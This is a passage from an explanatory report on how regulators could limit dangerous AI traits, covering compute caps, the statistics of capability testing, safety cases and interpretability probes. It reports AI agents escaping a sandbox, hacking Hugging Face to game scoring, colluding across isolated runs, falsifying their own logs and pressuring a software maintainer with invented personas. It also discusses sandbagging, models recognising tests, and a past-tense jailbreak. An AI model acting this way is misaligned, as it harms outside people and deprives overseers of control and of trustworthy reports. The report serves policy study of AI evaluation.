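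Scher and colleagues prefer limiting compute to testing for abilities largely because the parties wouldn't trust each other. Each side would need to verify what the other was doing, and large numbers of specialised chips are much easier to find and count than a model's skills. A limit on operations also applies before a model exists, while a test can reveal a dangerous ability only after the model has been trained. Chimera regulators chose the age of an embryo as their proxy for much the same reason.

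The ban would cover far more than the trait. Under the proposed limit, nobody could train another 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from scratch, though that 2024 model is no threat to humanity. The limit would be close to a whole-system ban on new large models, including those meant for medicine or for defending software. The authors would presumably accept this, since they think superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely would find such a broad ban absurd.

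### Why the compute proxy weakens

A fixed limit on training operations allows more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after the limit was set, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that originally required 8 × 10²⁴. After four years, it would produce one that originally required 64 × 10²⁴.

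AI that speeds up research would make this worse. If the halving time fell to four months, the limit would loosen by a factor of 64 in two years. METR's findings suggest that something like this may be happening, because faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. As AI gets better at improving algorithms, regulators can infer less about a system's capabilities from the amount of compute used to train it.

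Developers can also make models more capable with little increase in the computing that gets counted. They can let a finished model work on a problem for longer, or train a small model on a stronger one's answers. An agreement could count some of this computing too, but that would require monitoring how people use models as well as how they train them.

Chips spread while algorithms improve. Newer chips do more operations per second, so fewer are needed to reach the limit, and older ones go to smaller companies and private buyers. Regulators could respond by lowering both the operations limit and the number of chips that people may keep unregistered. If they kept lowering them, they would eventually have to inspect ordinary offices and perhaps homes, which would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few hundred data centres. Starting early helps because chips are easier to track from the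 factory than to find years later.

Scher and colleagues anticipate the problem with algorithms and would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but concede that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. The research ban may be necessary for the limit to last, but it loses much of the simplicity that made limits on compute attractive, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but have no similar way to measure research. Someone would have to decide whether a paper on cheaper training was a step towards superintelligence or only a way to reduce electricity costs, when it could easily be both.

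## What capability tests can prove

Regulators can enforce a limit on chips or training runs without finding out what a model can do. Nearly every other trait ban depends on a test, whether a company runs it before release or a prosecutor commissions it afterwards. A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one.

One success that other testers can reproduce proves that a model has a capability, but even a thousand failures show only that the testers did not find it. A model can easily fail at something it is able to do, but it is unlikely to succeed repeatedly at something it can't. A model that fails ten times to copy itself to another machine may be unable to do it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* describes this gap between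 competence and performance.

A prosecutor can prove that a model has a banned ability with one good demonstration, but a company that has to prove its model lacks the ability could test indefinitely without proving it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, called current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

### Three hundred clean trials

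Clean results still put an upper limit on the likely failure rate. Suppose testers send a model 300 independent requests for forbidden material and it never produces any. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives the same answer. The rule is familiar in medicine, where researchers have urged doctors to report an upper limit on the risk of complications that have not happened yet, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

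A 1% limit is not very reassuring for a popular product. If people make a million comparable requests a day, it allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more trials:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Failures a day still possible at a million comparable uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
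| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 |

Other industries have long faced this problem. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and proving that through flying alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. So in addition to testing, they analyse the design and add backups.

The arithmetic is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one independent trial than to 300. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A test written entirely in the present tense would have missed that failure, however many requests it contained.

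Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean results can still be useful evidence. Suppose a model passes every item in a set of 520 harmful requests, the size of a well-known public test. That result is about 14 times as likely if the model's failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur applied this standard to eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

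Better testers can partly make up for a small number of tests. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a method of attack works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If ordinary test prompts would expose a dangerous model once in 1,000 tries, a single failed attack of this kind is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from those prompts. But the success rate that companies like to report can mislead, because an attack that works equally well on safe and dangerous models can't distinguish them, even if it nearly always succeeds.

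Testers also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a running upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. If many kinds have appeared exactly once, more probably remain undiscovered. The researchers checked the method by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 in which they already knew every failure. A regulator would not know every failure in advance, and the limit would hold only if future users behaved like those in the sample.

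### A score of 48% against a limit of 50%

Suppose a law bans any model that can complete at least half of a defined class of cyberattacks, and a model completes 48 of 100 test tasks. The model seems legal, but another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 58%, so the test can't show whether the law bans the model.

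Shrinking the margin of error to 2 percentage points would take about 2,400 tasks. Specialists would have to write them, check that each one was solvable and keep them secret so that developers could not train on the answers.

Even with more tasks, someone would still have to decide which ones belong in the test. If the regulator replaced ten tasks that the model failed with ten easier ones that it could do, the model's score would rise from 48% to 58%. Legislators would also have to specify how many attempts the model gets. RepliBench, the British self-replication test, counted a model as successful if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, which gives a much higher figure than allowing only one attempt.

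### Why an AI model is a difficult thing to test

These statistical problems also arise when testing ordinary products such as light bulbs. Testing AI models adds others, starting with how much the results depend on the testers' effort. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A team that stopped after an afternoon might have passed the second model. Refusals can also hide an ability, so evaluators who want to know the most a model can do ask the developer to switch off its safeguards.

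A model can also change after the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains in ability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as refining the model for a particular task. A customer can add tools, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model.

A harmless-looking change can alter how a model tends to behave without affecting its test scores. The report describes an experiment that trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as before. A company that made its homework helper friendlier could therefore break a rule on flattery or bad advice while its old test certificate still looked valid.

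AI models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now old, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

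A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when testing propensities, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass. Test results can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may do things it would not do if it thought real people were involved.

Some models score below their ability on tests, which researchers call "sandbagging". In a 2025 exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues gave one team five models, some of which other researchers had altered to underperform under certain conditions. The team couldn't reliably identify the altered ones. A little extra training on the test task restored the altered models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the unaltered models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming. The exercise doesn't show how often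 ordinary models underperform, but it does show that an inspector who can only send questions to a model may be unable to tell whether it is underperforming.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It considers a model that behaves dangerously only in circumstances that testers rarely create. If those circumstances come up in one test conversation in a million and the testers hold 100,000 conversations, they have about a 90% chance of never seeing the dangerous behaviour. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't remove the difficulty. Looking inside the model could remove it, if the testers have an instrument that detects the relevant internal signal.

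### When the test itself does harm

To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and test it in realistic conditions. In July 2026, two organisations running cybersecurity tests this way lost control of them.

A law that required tests only before a public release would not cover models that are never released. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident caused mainly by a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models turn software flaws into attacks, with the usual filters off. The models were supposed to have no internet access beyond a service for installing software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them cheat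 on the test.

Three outside investigators, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's first account emphasised the agents' goal of getting the test's solutions, but METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the scoring worked.

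Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

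In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

These incidents are strong evidence of ability, because breaking into a well-defended company proves more about a model's hacking skill than a score on a practice exercise does. The incidents are weaker evidence of propensity. Nobody told the agents to deceive or attack outsiders, but AISI had not told them to leave real people alone either, and many had tasks that were impossible or that they had wrongly been led to think were impossible. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

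The counts also can't give a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included unauthorised actions, but one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries, so their runs were not independent either. The usual formulas for a margin of error apply only to independent runs.

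The cheating also weakens the rule that success proves ability. OpenAI's agents had to retrieve a secret piece of data from each target to show they had broken into it, and they worked out how to generate the data without attacking the target. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained it, and METR understands that they could have submitted it and passed. Passing that way would have shown real skill, but not the skill the test was meant to measure. Some agents also learned to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A regulator may therefore have to verify the logs as well as the score.

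AISI now plans to watch tests as they run and to make evaluators justify internet access. These precautions are sensible, but testing a more closely confined model may reveal less of what it can do. Any ban on developing or possessing a capability would also need an exemption for testers, like the one in the EU's ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material.

### Common tests and outside evaluators

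Regulators could compare results more easily if every developer ran the same tests, but the public tests cover the wrong things. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matched questions from existing tests to the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU's code of practice. It found 9,502 questions on handling several kinds of media, 31 on offensive cyber skill and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. Government institutes and companies have their own tests for some of these, including RepliBench, which narrows the gap, but regulators still lack a standard test for the traits that people most want to ban.

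Outside evaluators are the next improvement, and some, such as METR and AISI, already exist. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators inside their companies "employee-like" privileges, and that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

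Several American states have started to write such evaluators into law, with different degrees of compulsion:

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Lets the state recognise qualified evaluators, but doesn't make any developer use one |
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved evaluators |
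| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require licensed evaluators to assess the largest developers every six months |

METR's Hugging Face investigation shows how useful outside investigators can be and how much they depend on the company they are investigating. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 full transcripts and invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps. But OpenAI also set the scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgements in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry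 would not depend on companies' invitations.

METR has since asked for more access in future investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, have developers remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. That would help to explain why a model has a trait, but it could be very expensive for a large model.

### Arguing that an ability is absent

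Since no single test can prove that a capability is absent, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company claimed that a model would need to be very good at stealth and also understand its own situation to do this, and that Gemini met at most one of these conditions.

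Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's argument that Gemini was incapable of scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded that the evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the company's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in practice. For example, the company had not shown that Gemini wasn't underperforming.

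They also doubted that an AI would need great stealth to do severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. It did so because the company had a trusted route into other people's machines and ordinary checks failed. A model could therefore pass a test for a dangerous trait and still be dangerous, because the test was for the wrong trait.

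Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for publishing the document. They judged it by the standard of a real decision to deploy a model, while acknowledging that it may have been only a research exercise. Their broader objection, which would apply to any company, is that tests of a system's outward behaviour can't by themselves justify a decision on which many lives depend. They argue that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about how an organisation builds and manages its products as well.

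Jackson and colleagues discuss a more mathematical way to combine evidence, called a Bayesian network. It is a diagram of how events depend on one another, with a probability for each link, and a regulator could update it as test results and incident reports came in. The method is well established in medical diagnosis. For catastrophic AI risks, though, experts would have to estimate many of the probabilities, which they find hard to do accurately.

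### Measuring a trait from the inside

An inspector who could read a trait directly from a model's internal activity would depend less on the model's behaviour during the test. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose this for "agency", which they treat as separate from intelligence. They break it down into three parts:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks;
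- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance;
- goal persistence, or how stubbornly it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

Boddy and Joseph would train probes on examples of each part of agency. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to recognise a pattern in the numbers passing through an AI model as it works. Other researchers had already used probes to read, and then change, a chatbot's assumptions about a user's age, gender and education. With Boddy and Joseph's probes, engineers could turn agency up or down on a slider running from −1 to 1. Regulators could set an absolute ceiling for all agents and lower ceilings for those in sensitive industries.

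The proposal addresses a real problem. AISI blamed its incident partly on an agent that kept pursuing its goal when it should have stopped, and OpenAI called the prototype in the Hugging Face attack the "highly-persistent internal model". A test that measured only hacking skill would miss this persistence.

But nobody has yet built the full instrument, and Boddy and Joseph write that their approach "requires empirical validation". An agent needs persistence to finish a day's programming, so a low ceiling would ban much of what customers pay for. The slider's units depend on the examples engineers use to calibrate it, so a score of 0.4 might not mean the same thing in two companies' models. A probe could also detect talk about persistence rather than persistence itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current methods for explaining a model's inner workings rely on major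 simplifications and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

A probe might be useful well before it could support a legal limit. If it gave an unexpectedly high reading on a model that had behaved well in every test, an inspector would have a reason to investigate further. The inspector would need access to the model's weights, which developers guard closely.

### What a regulator needs besides a test

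The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A regulator who has to decide without those assurances will depend on rules about evidence as much as on the tests.

Access is the most basic requirement for testing a capability. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators first write a plan stating what they want to know, which version of the model they will test and what information they need. An arbitrator would settle disputes with the company. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding records. Any finding would apply only to the version and setting tested, so the company would need a new assessment after a significant change.

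The regulator must also decide how often it is willing to be wrong. A test can clear a model that should be illegal or fail one that should be legal, and for a given number of tasks, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If a test wrongly clears a banned model 5% of the time, a company that can take five independent tests and submit only the best result has about a 23% chance of getting a banned model cleared. Requiring companies to register every test in advance would prevent them from hiding the failures.

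When a score is too close to the limit to settle the question, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. On the 100-task test with its limit of 50%, a regulator who had to show with 95% confidence that a model was over the limit could act only if it scored 60 or more. A company that had to show with the same confidence that its model was under the limit would need a score of 40 or less. A model that scored 48 would be allowed on the market under the first rule but not under the second.

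It seems reasonable for the burden of proof to depend on the harm. The state could have to prove that a chatbot flatters teenagers too much, while the developer of a model that might help start a pandemic could have to prove it safe, much as the select agent rules require of a laboratory with a weakened strain. But Kaur's calculations suggest that no affordable number of clean results could certify that a failure is very rare. Unless the law accepted other evidence, such as proof that the developer had removed the relevant knowledge, a strict burden on developers would effectively ban every model for which the danger was plausible.

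Finally, somebody must be able to act on the result. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government could intervene only if an evaluation found that "imminent catastrophic risk is posed" by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That standard would protect companies from officials who overreact to a minor jailbreak, as Anthropic believes they did with Fable 5. But a capability test shows what a model could do and rarely shows that anyone is about to do it, so a regulator bound by the standard might have to wait even with convincing proof of a dangerous ability.
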